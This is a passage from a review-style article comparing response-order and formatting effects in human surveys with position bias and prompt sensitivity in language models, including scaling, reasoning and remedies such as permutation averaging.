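Krosnick and Alwin also mention many experiments that found no order effect. *A Cognitive Model of Response-Order Effects in Survey Measurement* (Schwarz, Hippler and Noelle-Neumann, 1992) describes the findings as inconsistent and the conditions for each effect as poorly specified. Answers on rating scales seem fairly stable. *Effects of Response Option Order on Likert-Type Psychometric Properties and Reactions* reviews ten studies that changed the order of the options on such scales, for example by starting with "strongly disagree" instead of "strongly agree". In nine of them, the average rating moved by 0.04 to 0.18 standard deviations,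 and in the tenth by 0.66.

The preferred place also depends on what people are choosing. Bar-Hillel (2015), in *Position Effects in Choice from Simultaneous Displays*, notes that people favour dishes at the beginning or end of a restaurant menu, but exam answers in the middle. In an experiment described by the British Psychological Society, people choosing among five similar items took the central one about 23% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. They even favoured the middle of five identical pairs of white socks.

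### The first comparisons with models

In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) compared how models respond to survey questions with what psychologists already knew about how people do. They changed questions from an American opinion survey in five ways that shift people's answers, such as inviting agreement ("Wouldn't you agree that...") or removing the middle of a scale. To test answer order, they reversed the options in 271 questions. They also introduced three kinds of misspelling that people are supposed to read without trouble, such as scrambling all but the first and last letters of each word. Nine models (seven from the Llama 2 family and two versions of GPT-3.5) answered each version 50 times with random sampling.

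No model's answers shifted in the same direction as people's for all five changes, and misspellings significantly changed the answers of every model. Changes that sway people generally had less effect on the Llama 2 chat models, which Meta had trained further on human feedback, than on the base models. But where misspellings had a significant effect on both, the effect was larger for the chat models in 23 of 29 comparisons.

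The misspelling result is more convincing than the answer-order result. The researchers did not survey people themselves, so they judged order effects against the expectation that people favour the top of a written list, which human studies support only some of the time. Their printed formula also subtracts how often an option is chosen at the top of the list from how often it is chosen at the bottom, so a preference for the top would come out negative, although they treat positive values as human-like. This may be a misprint, but it makes the direction of their order result hard to interpret.

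Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, separated the effect of an answer's letter from the effect of its place by assigning both at random. All the models they tested had statistically significant preferences for certain letters and certain places on most survey questions. Letter preferences were more common, and the preference for A tended to be stronger than the preference for the first place, especially in small models. They collected enough answers to detect even slight preferences, so a significant preference isn't necessarily a large one. Krosnick and Alwin's experiment changed only the order of the answers, so it can't be compared with the letter result.

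### Good colours, poor colours and conflicting documents

Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2026), in *Fragile preferences*, found a pattern that may look less human. They asked nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, which of two colours was better for a child's room, and asked three older models to choose between job applicants in the same way. The models tended to favour the first option when both were good and the second when both were poor, though the point where the preference switched varied by model.

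The pattern seems to depend on how highly the model rates the options. In English, GPT-4o mini tended to choose blue tones over pastel ones, and it favoured the first of two blues and the second of two pastels. In Hebrew, all three preferences reversed.

Yin and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, nobody has documented this pattern in people. But they didn't test people, and satisficing, which means taking the first acceptable option, could produce something similar. Someone who satisfices will choose the first of two good colours, but may reject the first of two poor colours and end up with the second. Krosnick and Alwin expected people to favour early options most when several seemed highly suitable. Establishing a difference between people and the model would require an experiment in which people chose between the same colours. Yin and colleagues also selected pairs for which the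 model's choice changed with the order, so their results can't show how often such changes occur.

A study of Gemma 4, a recent open-weight model from Google, concerns documents instead of answer options. Fitch (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Order*, gave a small version of the model two short texts that recommended different words, such as Agile and Waterfall, two ways of managing a project. The model then had to say which one to use. Fitch swapped both the order of the texts and the word that each recommended, which gave four prompts for every pair of words:

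| Prompt | First text | Second text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Older, Agile | Newer, Waterfall |
| 2 | Newer, Waterfall | Older, Agile |
| 3 | Older, Waterfall | Newer, Agile |
| 4 | Newer, Agile | Older, Waterfall |

If $e_k$ is the logarithm of the model's odds of Waterfall over Agile in prompt $k$, the position effect is

$$\frac{e_1 - e_2 - e_3 + e_4}{4}.$$

Waterfall comes second in prompts 1 and 4 and first in the other two, so a negative result means the model is biased toward the first text. Any general bias toward the word Waterfall adds the same amount to all four terms and cancels out. Any bias toward the newer text also cancels out.

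Gemma favoured the first text in all ten versions of the experiment, but the effect ranged from −0.172 to −0.884 depending on the headings and wording. If nothing else had influenced the choice, these values would correspond to probabilities of 54% and 71% for the first text's word. The effect was strongest when the headings were neutral and the texts differed only in the recommended word, which left little else to influence the choice. Presenting one text as an official guideline and the other as a recent update had about four times the effect of position in the clearest comparison. The experiment covered only 13 pairs of words and one model, so the consistent preference for the first text may not hold more widely.

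### How similar the effects are

In the Colombian exam, the standard deviation of accuracy across the four answer positions was about 1 point. It was 5.5 points for GPT-3.5 on MMLU and 0.42 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The comparison is rough because the tests differ in difficulty, but a model's average accuracy doesn't have to depend on answer position more than people's does.

Exams may also make people look steadier than a fair comparison would, because candidates balance their answers over the whole test. A model can't do this when each question comes in a fresh prompt, as is normal in testing. Attali and Bar-Hillel's isolated questions are a closer match, and people answering those favoured the middle by up to 3 or 4 to 1. When Ovcharov hid the exam questions from Claude Sonnet 4.6, it chose the last option about 4.5 times as often as the first. People who guess can have a similarly strong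 preference.

Flip rates are harder to compare between people and models. A tester can give a model the same question in all 24 orders with no memory of the earlier ones, but people would remember, so the human studies compare groups who saw different orders. Changes in opposite directions can cancel out in a group average, as they can in a model's accuracy. The small shifts on human rating scales therefore don't prove that individuals are steadier than the direct-decision models that Gao and colleagues tested.

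People and models both vary in which answer position they favour. People favour the middle options in an isolated exam question, the top of a card and both ends of a menu, so models have no single human pattern to match. For people, much of this variation seems to come from the task. Models can differ on the same task, as LLaMA and Falcon did on MMLU. Individual people may also do so, but group averages would hide it.

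The closest similarity between people and language models is that order affects both more when they are less sure of the answer. When the correct answer was option D, the lowest-scoring Colombian applicants lost more than twice as much accuracy as the highest-scoring ones. Similarly, less accurate models change their answers more often when the options are reordered. This supports the view that order mainly matters when two answers seem almost equally good, and suggests that this effect isn't specific to language models.

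Tjuatja and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about models, finding that they were unlikely to change their answers significantly on questions where they had been more uncertain, whereas confident people resist such changes. However, they measured uncertainty by how widely a model's answers to one version of a question were spread over the options. A model that always chose A would look perfectly certain by this measure, yet reversing the options would change all its answers. Ok and colleagues found that, on individual questions, answers flipped more often when options were nearly tied.

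A real difference between people and models is most likely in how they respond to changes in separators, spacing and capitals, but none of the human studies above varied these features. The closest evidence is from *Reducing Position Effects in Guessing from Multiple-Choice Questions* (Palmer and Sauer, 2017), which found that guessers avoided the first and last options less when the options had dashes or shapes instead of letters or numbers. Labels can therefore influence people even when they carry no information about the answer. However, letters and numbers show which options are at the ends of a series, a cue that a colon after "Answer" doesn't give.

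Two added colons ruined the accuracy of the smallest Llama 2, and it is still hard to imagine them doing the same to a person. But that result came from likelihood scoring, which compares the probabilities a model assigns to each answer letter. Human exams have no equivalent, because an examiner marks only the answer a candidate writes down. A fair test would give people and models the same questions in the same layouts and mark only their written answers.

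## Whether the effect shrinks with size, training and reasoning

Most of the large effects described so far come from models released in 2024 or earlier, many with fewer than 20 billion parameters. If sensitivity to layout and order is a weakness of small models with limited training, it should be fading by now. Two studies of newer models reached nearly opposite conclusions. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) concluded that size and written reasoning greatly reduce position bias, and that reasoning models are almost immune to it. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) concluded that leading commercial models lose about as much accuracy from small changes to a prompt as open-weight models do. The two studies changed different things in the prompt, which explains much of the disagreement.

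### Moving the right answer through the list

Li and colleagues ran the 14,042 questions of MMLU four times, putting the right answer at A in the first run, B in the second, C in the third and D in the fourth. They report the gap between a model's highest and lowest accuracy over the four runs. A model that always answered A would score 100% in the first run and 0% in the others, a gap of 100 points, while a model with no preference for a letter or position would have a gap near zero.

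The models range from a Qwen 3 with 1.7 billion parameters to DeepSeek-V4 with 1.6 trillion, and also include GPT-5.2, whose size is not public. Each model answered directly or after the instruction "Let's think step by step", with or without five solved examples. None used a separate reasoning mode in these runs. The table gives the gaps in percentage points.

| Model | Direct, no examples | Direct, five examples | Step by step, no examples | Step by step, five examples |
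|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3, 1.7 billion parameters | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen 3, 8 billion | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Qwen 3, 30 billion | 8.6 | 19.8 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| Qwen 3, 32 billion | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen 3, 235 billion | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, 685 billion | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4, 1.6 trillion | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

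The evidence that the effect shrinks comes from two comparisons in this table. When the models answered directly after five examples, the gap was 56.9 points for the smallest model and 2.2 for GPT-5.2. When the models had no examples, asking them to think step by step cut the average gap from 8.0 points to 3.5.

Li and colleagues then switched on the reasoning mode of the two DeepSeek models. DeepSeek-V3.2 became almost equally accurate wherever the right answer was placed. Without reasoning, its accuracy gaps between answer positions had already been small in English, but were between 6.7 and 12.4 points in the other four languages tested. DeepSeek-V4's accuracy already varied little with position, so reasoning had little room to reduce the gap. Reasoning also made DeepSeek-V4 slightly less accurate, which the researchers attribute to overthinking easy questions.

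### How steady the decline is

The fall from 56.9 points to 2.2 was measured with five examples in the prompt, the setting that was worst for the smallest model. Without examples, that model's gap was 15.3 points, and with step-by-step reasoning it was 5.1, not far from GPT-5.2's 3.6. The five examples therefore caused most of the 56.9-point gap. Li and colleagues point out that the right answers in such examples may not be spread evenly over the letters. A small model could pick up that pattern, much as GPT-3 favored the most frequent and most recent labels in its prompt.

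The gaps for direct answers don't decline steadily with size either. Without examples, the gap was 6.6 points at 8 billion parameters, 12.1 at 235 billion and 8.1 at 1.6 trillion. For the seven models of known size, the rank correlation between size and gap is −0.85 with step-by-step reasoning and no examples, but only between −0.3 and −0.5 in the other three settings. With so few models, correlations that weak can easily arise by chance.

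A parameter count is also a crude measure of a model. Two Qwen models have almost the same number of parameters, but with five examples the 30-billion-parameter model had a gap of 19.8 points and the 32-billion-parameter model had a gap of 3.4. The 30-billion-parameter model is a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, so in that sense it is the smaller model.

Of the eight models, GPT-5.2 had the largest gap with step-by-step reasoning and five examples. The next table shows the gaps for five of the models with step-by-step reasoning and no examples.

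| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Japanese | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3, 1.7 billion parameters | 5.1 | 19.5 | 12.8 | 19.9 | 20.1 |
| Qwen 3, 32 billion | 2.9 | 2.6 | 29.5 | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Qwen 3, 235 billion | 2.7 | 3.1 | 1.3 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 4.1 |

In Chinese, GPT-5.2 was slightly more sensitive to the position of the right answer than the smallest Qwen was. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen had almost no gap in four languages but a gap of 29.5 points in Arabic. Isolated jumps like this may come from the scoring program missing many answers with one particular letter in one language, rather than from a preference in the model. DeepSeek-V4's gaps were small in every language, and with 1,425 questions per language, chance alone could produce a gap of up to about 2 points.

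Size helped less when the task was to find information. Li and colleagues gave the models 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer, and tested that document in five different positions. Averaged over four languages, the gap between positions was 8.0 points for the smallest Qwen and 2.2 for GPT-5.2. For the six models in between, which had from 8 billion to 1.6 trillion parameters, it was between 3.2 and 4.1 points. Some of that is chance, because each language had only 500 questions. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) finds that when models write multiple-choice questions, larger ones do not reliably spread the right answers more evenly across positions.

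The MMLU gap also can't distinguish a preference for a letter from a preference for a position, because the labels always ran from A to D. It detects only preferences that most questions share, so it misses changes that cancel out, as Claude Haiku 4.5's largely did. In English, large models have therefore mostly lost their consistent preference for one letter or position, but their individual answers could still depend on the order of the options.

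### Fifteen ways to disturb a question

Romanou and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, took six multiple-choice tests, including MMLU, ARC and GPQA, and altered the questions in 15 ways that should leave the right answer the same. The alterations fall into four groups:

- Word damage covers typing errors, split or merged words, deleted function words such as "of", and extra spaces in the text.
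- Padding puts five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at the beginning and end of the prompt.
- Additions include a persona for the model and an emotional appeal.
- Paraphrases reword the question, with GPT-4o as the writer.

In a check of the riskiest kinds of word damage, GPT-5 compared 2,400 altered questions with the originals and judged that only five had lost something the answer depended on. None of the study's 15 alterations changes the order of the options or examples, so its results can't directly contradict those on position bias.

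The table shows how many points each model lost to the worst alteration in each group, averaged over the six tests, with no solved examples in the prompt.

| Model | Original accuracy | Word damage | Padding | Additions | Paraphrases | Average of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 | 2.58 |
| GPT-5 | 74.0% | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 | 5.13 |
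| Qwen 3, 32 billion parameters | 81.5% | 7.54 | 5.41 | 0.83 | 0.49 | 3.57 |
| Qwen 3, 8 billion | 78.5% | 8.50 | 16.47 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 6.63 |
| Qwen 3, 4 billion | 75.7% | 9.27 | 7.17 | 0.79 | 1.18 | 4.60 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 66.4% | 7.49 | 6.65 | 1.88 | 0.88 | 4.23 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 64.7% | 7.08 | 10.51 | 5.31 | −0.01 | 5.72 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 43.5% | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | 0.00 | 11.45 |

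The last column averages four worst cases, so it overstates the effect of a typical alteration. Averaged over all 15 alterations, the loss is 1.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5, 4.1 for GPT-5 and 4.7 for the small Llama, which has 8 billion parameters. This makes the case that size doesn't reduce sensitivity look stronger, because GPT-5 is almost as sensitive as the small Llama by this measure.

The GPT-5 results are doubtful, however. Romanou and colleagues ran the model with minimal reasoning, and it scored below a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on the original questions, which can't be a fair measure of what GPT-5 can do. Ten of the alterations, from spaces around punctuation to paraphrases, each lowered its score by 3.5 to 5.7 points, but none of the ten lowered the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's score by more than 1.5. Because such different changes produced such similar losses, a common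 cause seems likelier than ten separate weaknesses. It might be a difference in how the altered runs generated or extracted the answers.

A single alteration also changed the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. That figure includes swaps between two nearly tied models, so the size of the changes matters more. Swapping two neighbours in a ranking of six gives a Spearman correlation of 0.94 with the original. The average correlation was 0.82 for typing errors, equivalent to about three such swaps, and 0.63 for added line breaks, equivalent to about six. With solved examples in the prompt, the averages rose to 0.95 for typing errors and 0.74 for line breaks.

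### Sensitivity as a share of the variance

Romanou and colleagues also asked how much of the variation in a model's results comes from the prompt instead of the difficulty of the questions. Let $Y$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, $D$ the question and $P$ the version of the prompt. The variance of $Y$ then splits into two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \operatorname{Var}_D\bigl(\mathbb{E}_P[Y \mid D]\bigr) + \mathbb{E}_D\bigl[\operatorname{Var}_P(Y \mid D)\bigr].$$

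The first part is large if the model gets some questions right in nearly every version and others wrong in nearly every version. The second is large if the model gets the same question right in some versions and wrong in others. The brittleness score is the second part divided by the total. To get one score per model, the researchers add up each part across all the tests before dividing.

Prompts accounted for about half of the variance for most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter for the two commercial models. These shares are upper limits because each prompt version ran only once, so random differences between runs count as effects of the prompt.

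The share is also a poor guide to how many answers change. In this invented example, two models each answer ten questions in several versions:

| | Always right | Right in half the versions | Always wrong | Accuracy | Total variance | Variance from prompts | Brittleness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 5 | 3 | 2 | 65% | 0.2275 | 0.075 | 33% |
| Stronger model | 7 | 3 | 0 | 85% | 0.1275 | 0.075 | 59% |

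Both models answer three questions inconsistently. The stronger one gets a much higher brittleness score only because it has learned to answer the two questions that the weaker one always gets wrong. A model that makes a new guess every time also gets a high score, because it gets no question consistently right or wrong.

On MMLU and GPQA, prompts accounted for more than half of the variance in scores. Romanou and colleagues take this as a sign of saturation: the models have become similarly competent and now differ mainly in how well they cope with altered prompts. That is plausible for MMLU, but GPQA is much harder, and a high brittleness score there could just as well come from small models guessing.

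### Padding and damaged words

Padding is the closest thing to a pure formatting change in this study, and it hurt the commercial models far less than the small ones. The worst padding lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by 1.87 points and GPT-5's by 0.77, compared with 21.61 for the small Llama. Romanou and colleagues estimated the uncertainty by resampling the six tests. The 95% interval is 0.15 to 4.77 points for Claude and 15.08 to 28.48 for the small Llama, so this difference doesn't depend on one or two tests. For word damage, the intervals are 4.22 to 10.12 for Claude and 5.01 to 17.17 for the small Llama, which overlap so much that the two models may be equally affected.

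Nearly all of the small Llama's padding loss comes from quotation marks. They halved its accuracy, from 43.5% to 21.9%, while spaces or line breaks lowered it only to about 40%. With solved examples in the prompt, quotation marks lowered it from 33.1% to 10.7%. Guessing would give more than 20%, so a loss of knowledge can't explain the 10.7%. The models had to put the final letter inside a special tag, and the scoring program checked only that tag. The quotation marks most likely led the small Llama to leave out the tag. If so, the large difference in padding loss between models is mainly a difference in how reliably they follow instructions about their output, as the scoring explanation predicts.

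Within a model family, sensitivity to padding did not fall steadily with size. Padding lowered the score of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen by more than twice as much as that of the 4-billion-parameter version, and the 32-billion-parameter version lost the least. Padding also lowered scores in other families. In a smaller set of runs on three tests, an 8-billion-parameter Mistral lost 17.7 points and a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 lost 16.6.

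Damaging the words in a question differs from changing a separator. The default settings give every word a 50% chance of a typing error, which makes the question harder for people to read too. Some loss of accuracy is therefore unsurprising, and it is weak evidence about whether meaningless features mislead models. With the mildest change in the group, adding spaces around punctuation, Claude lost 0.2 points and no open-weight model lost more than 1.1.

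Claude's largest loss, 6.49 points, came from a spacing change in which a program inserts one to ten spaces after randomly chosen characters, splitting many words. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen lost only 1.2 points to the same change. Tokenization is a likely reason for losses of this kind, but it applies to both models. The result shows that a much more capable model isn't always steadier.

Scores can fall even further on tasks without answer options. On HumanEval, a test of short programming tasks, word damage lowered the score of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 from 47.6% to 1.8%. The models had copied the damaged words into their programs, which then failed to run even where the logic was right. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, padding lowered the 32-billion-parameter Qwen's score from 65.1% to 20.5%, but Llama 3.3's only from 53.8% to 49.2%. On the multiple-choice tests, padding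 had lowered Qwen's scores slightly less than Llama 3.3's.

### What written reasoning changes

Step-by-step reasoning cut the average position gap by more than half, but it did much less against word damage. Romanou and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5 with and without it on typing errors, deleted words and extra spaces:

| | Original questions | Damaged questions | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without step-by-step reasoning | 92.00% | 89.21% | 2.79 |
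| With step-by-step reasoning | 93.02% | 90.64% | 2.38 |

Reasoning reduced the loss by 0.41 points, or about 15%. The difference is statistically significant, but the comparison is large enough to detect very small effects. These runs left out questions for which the program could not find an answer in the reply, so the remaining loss must come from the answers themselves. That loss is smaller than the 5.1 points Claude lost on average from the same three alterations in the main results. Part of the difference may be that unreadable replies no longer counted as wrong, though the calculation also gave larger tests more weight.

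Reasoning should help more with reordered options than with damaged text, because a reordered list still contains all the information. A model that writes out its reasoning can restate and compare the options after it has read the question and the full list, which makes up for some of the limits of left-to-right processing. But if a typing error turns the name of one chemical into another, the model starts reasoning from the wrong question, and more reasoning won't help.

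Li and colleagues found some direct evidence that comparison helps in the document task. They examined 65 questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better in reasoning mode. In ordinary mode, the model had failed to reconcile conflicting documents on 38% of these questions, and on 28% it had cited documents but missed the most relevant one. They found no clear reason for the rest.

Romanou and colleagues also tested whether damage to the prompt carries over into the reasoning. They had GPT-5 grade Claude's reasoning from 0 to 100, and the grades were about 2 points lower for damaged questions. Reasoning with higher grades also led to right answers more often, but this is weak evidence because the grading prompt included the right answer. They instructed GPT-5 to judge only the reasoning, but a grader that knows the answer may be more likely to find fault with reasoning that leads to a different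 one.

The claim that reasoning models have almost no position bias is based on two models from one company. Reasoning also seems to help less when models write questions instead of answering them. In *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*, the reasoning version of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model distributed right answers across positions only slightly more evenly than the ordinary version, and DeepSeek's reasoning model had a relatively strong bias.

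### Size in the studies of 2024

Researchers already disagreed about size in 2024. He, Rungta and colleagues (2024), in *Does Prompt Formatting Have Any Impact on LLM Performance?*, reported that larger models were steadier. They wrote the same prompts in plain text, in Markdown, and in the data layouts YAML and JSON, and gave them to versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. These were the worst and best scores on MMLU and HumanEval:

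| Model | MMLU | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50.0% (Markdown) to 59.7% (JSON) | 40.2% (plain text) to 59.8% (JSON) |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 77.8% (JSON) to 81.3% (Markdown) | 22.0% (JSON) to 76.2% (plain text) |
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | 73.9% (JSON) to 81.2% (Markdown) | 82.9% (plain text) to 86.6% (Markdown) |

The best layout for GPT-3.5 on MMLU was the worst for both versions of GPT-4, so the models had not simply learned to cope with one difficult layout. The older GPT-4 scored only 22.0% on HumanEval with a JSON prompt because it usually wrote some reasoning in plain text and then stopped without writing the program.

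He and colleagues also report that GPT-3.5 gave identical responses to the Markdown and JSON prompts on only 16% of the MMLU questions, while GPT-4's responses matched on more than half for every pair of layouts. The 16% figure probably counts replies with the same choice but different wording as different responses. If it compared only the chosen options, it would almost certainly be higher, because with accuracies of 50.0% and 59.7%, even two unrelated sets of answers would both be right on about 30% of the questions.

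GPT-4 also had newer training than GPT-3.5, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of size. Studies that compared several sizes from one model family are better suited to this, and they found a smaller effect of size. *ProSA* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested eight open-weight models on 12 versions of each prompt, which differed mostly in wording, such as whether the prompt assigned a role or offered encouragement. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 was the least sensitive, but two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters also did well, and versions of Qwen 1.5 from 7 to 72 billion parameters were about equally sensitive.

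Using their index, Chatterjee and colleagues found that the 7-billion-parameter OLMo was considerably more sensitive on MMLU than the 1-billion version, and that a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 was not reliably less sensitive than a 7-billion one. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* cites the study by Cao and colleagues, in which the standard deviation of the Llama 2 chat models' scores across prompts rose slightly, from 13.3 points for the 7-billion version to 15.6 for the 70-billion version, although the average score rose too. FormatSpread had also found wide spreads in the largest Llama 2.

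### Instruction tuning and solved examples

Chatterjee and colleagues compared four base models with their instruction-tuned versions on MMLU. Each pair below lists the base model's index first and the tuned version's second. A higher index means that the probabilities of the replies changed more between versions of a prompt.

| Model | Template | Spelling errors | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
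| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 1.12 / 0.81 | 0.08 / 0.08 | 0.16 / 0.14 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 1.11 / 1.05 | 0.09 / 0.09 | 0.11 / 0.13 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 1.22 / 1.46 | 0.07 / 0.11 | 0.11 / 0.13 |
| OLMo, 7 billion | 1.67 / 1.50 | 0.20 / 0.53 | 0.19 / 0.83 |

Tuning made three of the four models less sensitive to the template, but it made most of them more sensitive to paraphrases, and OLMo much more so. Part of that increase may come from the index itself. Tuned models often put nearly all their probability on one wording of a reply, so a small change to that wording can greatly reduce the reply's probability. This raises the index even if the model still picks the same option.

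The kind of training seems to matter more than whether a model has had any. Chatterjee and colleagues also trained the Llama 2 base model only on FLAN, a collection of tasks that includes many multiple-choice questions in many templates. Its template index fell from 1.12 to 0.23, while the index for Meta's own chat version was 0.81. This fits the first explanation, that models respond to layout because of what they have learned about it. A model that has seen the same kind of question in many layouts would be less likely to learn to treat the layout as a clue.

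In the 2024 studies, adding solved examples to the prompt reduced the effect most reliably. A single example lowered the template index of the Llama 2 base model from 1.12 to 0.51 and that of the Mistral base model from 1.22 to 0.20, and further examples added little. The tuned Mistral model's index fell only from 1.46 to 1.39. Zhuo and colleagues also saw the largest gain from the first example, and found that larger models kept improving with more examples. An example shows the model what form of answer to give, so the model doesn't have to infer this from the layout.

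In the 2026 results, however, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen lost 27.3 points from padding when given solved examples, compared with 16.5 without them. Solved examples also greatly increased the smallest Qwen's position gap. Examples can evidently show a model what form its answer should take while also introducing new patterns for it to follow.

### Steady models and easy tests

Newer models can also look steadier because the tests have become too easy for them. Zhuo and colleagues measure sensitivity as the probability that two different versions of a prompt disagree about whether the model is right. If a model is right with 11 of 12 versions of a question, 11 of the 66 possible pairs disagree, which gives 0.17. If it is right with six, 36 pairs disagree, which gives 0.55. For a model with average accuracy $A$ over $n$ versions, the score for the whole test can't exceed

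$$2A(1-A)\,\frac{n}{n-1}.$$

With 12 versions and an accuracy of 96%, the score cannot exceed 0.08. Zhuo and colleagues generally count a score below 0.1 as high robustness, so a model with 96% accuracy would qualify regardless of how it behaved on the questions it sometimes got wrong. Flip rates have a similar limit. The brittleness score errs in the other direction because it can rise when a model masters more questions, as the invented example showed. The same progress could therefore look like greater robustness in one study and greater brittleness in another, depending on the measure.

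Comparing models of equal accuracy avoids both problems. Claude Opus 4.5 and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen have almost the same accuracy on the original *Brittlebench* questions, 78.6% and 78.5%. Padding lowered Claude's accuracy by 1.9 points and Qwen's by 16.5, so a ceiling can't explain that difference. Word damage lowered their accuracy by 6.5 and 8.5 points. In this comparison, the commercial model is much steadier when meaningless padding surrounds the question, but only slightly steadier when the text of the question is damaged.

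Showing that order has stopped mattering also requires a suitable statistical test. An ordinary test may find no significant difference between two orders because it had too few questions. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* adds an equivalence test, which checks whether the data can rule out a difference of more than 2 points in either direction. A small sample fails this test even if the two scores are equal.

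GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 are no longer their developers' newest models. GPT-6.1 Sol, a more recent model, changed its answers on MMLU no more often when the options were reordered than when the exact prompt was repeated. Few MMLU questions are hard enough to make such a model waver, so this result doesn't show whether it would be as steady on harder ones. Even the steadiest model that Wang, Zhou and colleagues tested in 2026 changed some of its film-review ratings when the examples were in a different order.

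## Whether the effect can be removed, and what removal shows

The four explanations predict that different remedies should work, so testing a remedy is also a way of testing the cause.

| Explanation | What should remove the effect | What should happen to accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Layout is information the model has learned to use | Training on many layouts | It rises mainly in layouts like those used in training |
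| The scoring method creates the effect | A scorer that recognises every valid answer | It rises where the old scorer missed right answers |
| A preference for a letter or place overrides the answer | Measuring the preference and subtracting it | It rises, because hidden right answers reappear |
| Order only decides near-ties | Anything that settles ties the same way each time | It hardly changes |

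On its own, a flip rate of zero proves little about the model. If software sorted the options alphabetically before passing them to the model, the prompt would be the same whatever order the user chose. The answer could not depend on that order, even though the model had not changed. The effect on accuracy and how deeply a remedy has to intervene to work are more informative.

### Averaging over option orders

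The simplest remedy is to ask the question in several orders and average the probability that each option receives. For an option $o$ and a set of orders $\Pi$, the average is

$$\bar{P}(o) = \frac{1}{|\Pi|} \sum_{\pi \in \Pi} P(o \mid \pi).$$

Full permutation uses every possible order, which takes 24 runs for four options and more than 3.6 million for ten. The starting order can't affect the result, because every starting order leads to the same set. Cyclic permutation needs only four runs for four options, using the same rotations that PriDe applies to its sample: ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC. These rotations don't balance which options appear next to each other, since B comes directly after A in three of the four. The 24 orders form six such cycles, and two cycles can lead to different answers.

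In *Bits or permutations?*, Khan, L and Misri (2026) tested cyclic averaging on two small Qwen 3 models with 1,200 four-option questions and likelihood scoring. They also rounded the models' weights to fewer bits, which saves memory but damages the model. The flip rates in the table compare orders from one cycle with orders from the reversed cycle, before and after averaging.

| Model | Accuracy, one order | Accuracy, four orders averaged | Flip rate, one order | Flip rate after averaging |
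|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 67.4% | 71.2% | 27.7% | 15.3% |
| 0.6 billion | 49.4% | 54.8% | 41.6% | 19.3% |
| 0.6 billion, 4-bit weights | 35.1% | 47.8% | 64.1% | 31.0% |
| 0.6 billion, 3-bit weights | 25.4% | 26.0% | 75.0% | 71.2% |

Accuracy rose most in the model with 4-bit weights, which chose A 78% of the time. When asked what would be most useful at home during a power failure, this model chose whatever was at A in all four orders, so it was right only once. But averaging its probabilities across the orders gave the correct answer, flashlights and batteries, 0.38, against 0.24 for the next option. Khan and colleagues selected this question because it shows the mechanism clearly, but the 12.6-point gain over all the questions suggests that it wasn't a rare case. The model with 3-bit weights was guessing, so it had no preference for the correct answer that averaging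 could reveal.

This strongly supports the bias account. The damaged model could still judge the options to some extent, but its preference for one letter hid that ability. Such a preference explains less in the undamaged models. Between a quarter and a third of their flips were from one wrong answer to another, and preventing those doesn't raise accuracy.

Averaging also allows a stricter test of the bias account. If the belief-times-prior formula is right and the tester averages log probabilities instead of probabilities, the letter preferences add the same amount to every option's score over a full cycle, so any two cycles must agree. This holds even if the letter preferences differ from question to question. In the model with 4-bit weights, the two cycles still disagreed on 27.1% of the questions. The order must therefore also change how this model rates the options' contents, perhaps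 because it rates an option higher next to one neighbour than next to another.

### Subtracting a constant preference

PriDe avoids most of the extra runs by estimating one preference from a small sample and dividing it out. In *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models*, Liu, Go and colleagues (2026) compared this method with seven others on one direct-decision model built from the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen 3. They trained the model on 891,107 examples, with the right answers spread evenly across the list positions, and tested it on seven sets of questions with up to 151 options.

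The table shows the model's average accuracy, how far its worst-case accuracy fell below that, and how much text the model has to process relative to a single ordinary run. Worst-case accuracy is the share of questions the model answers correctly in every order tested.

| Remedy | Average accuracy | Loss in the worst case | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.9% | 10.4 | 1 |
| PriDe, applied to places | 67.9% | 12.5 | About 1 |
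| Training twice on the data, with new option orders | 68.6% | 9.8 | 1 |
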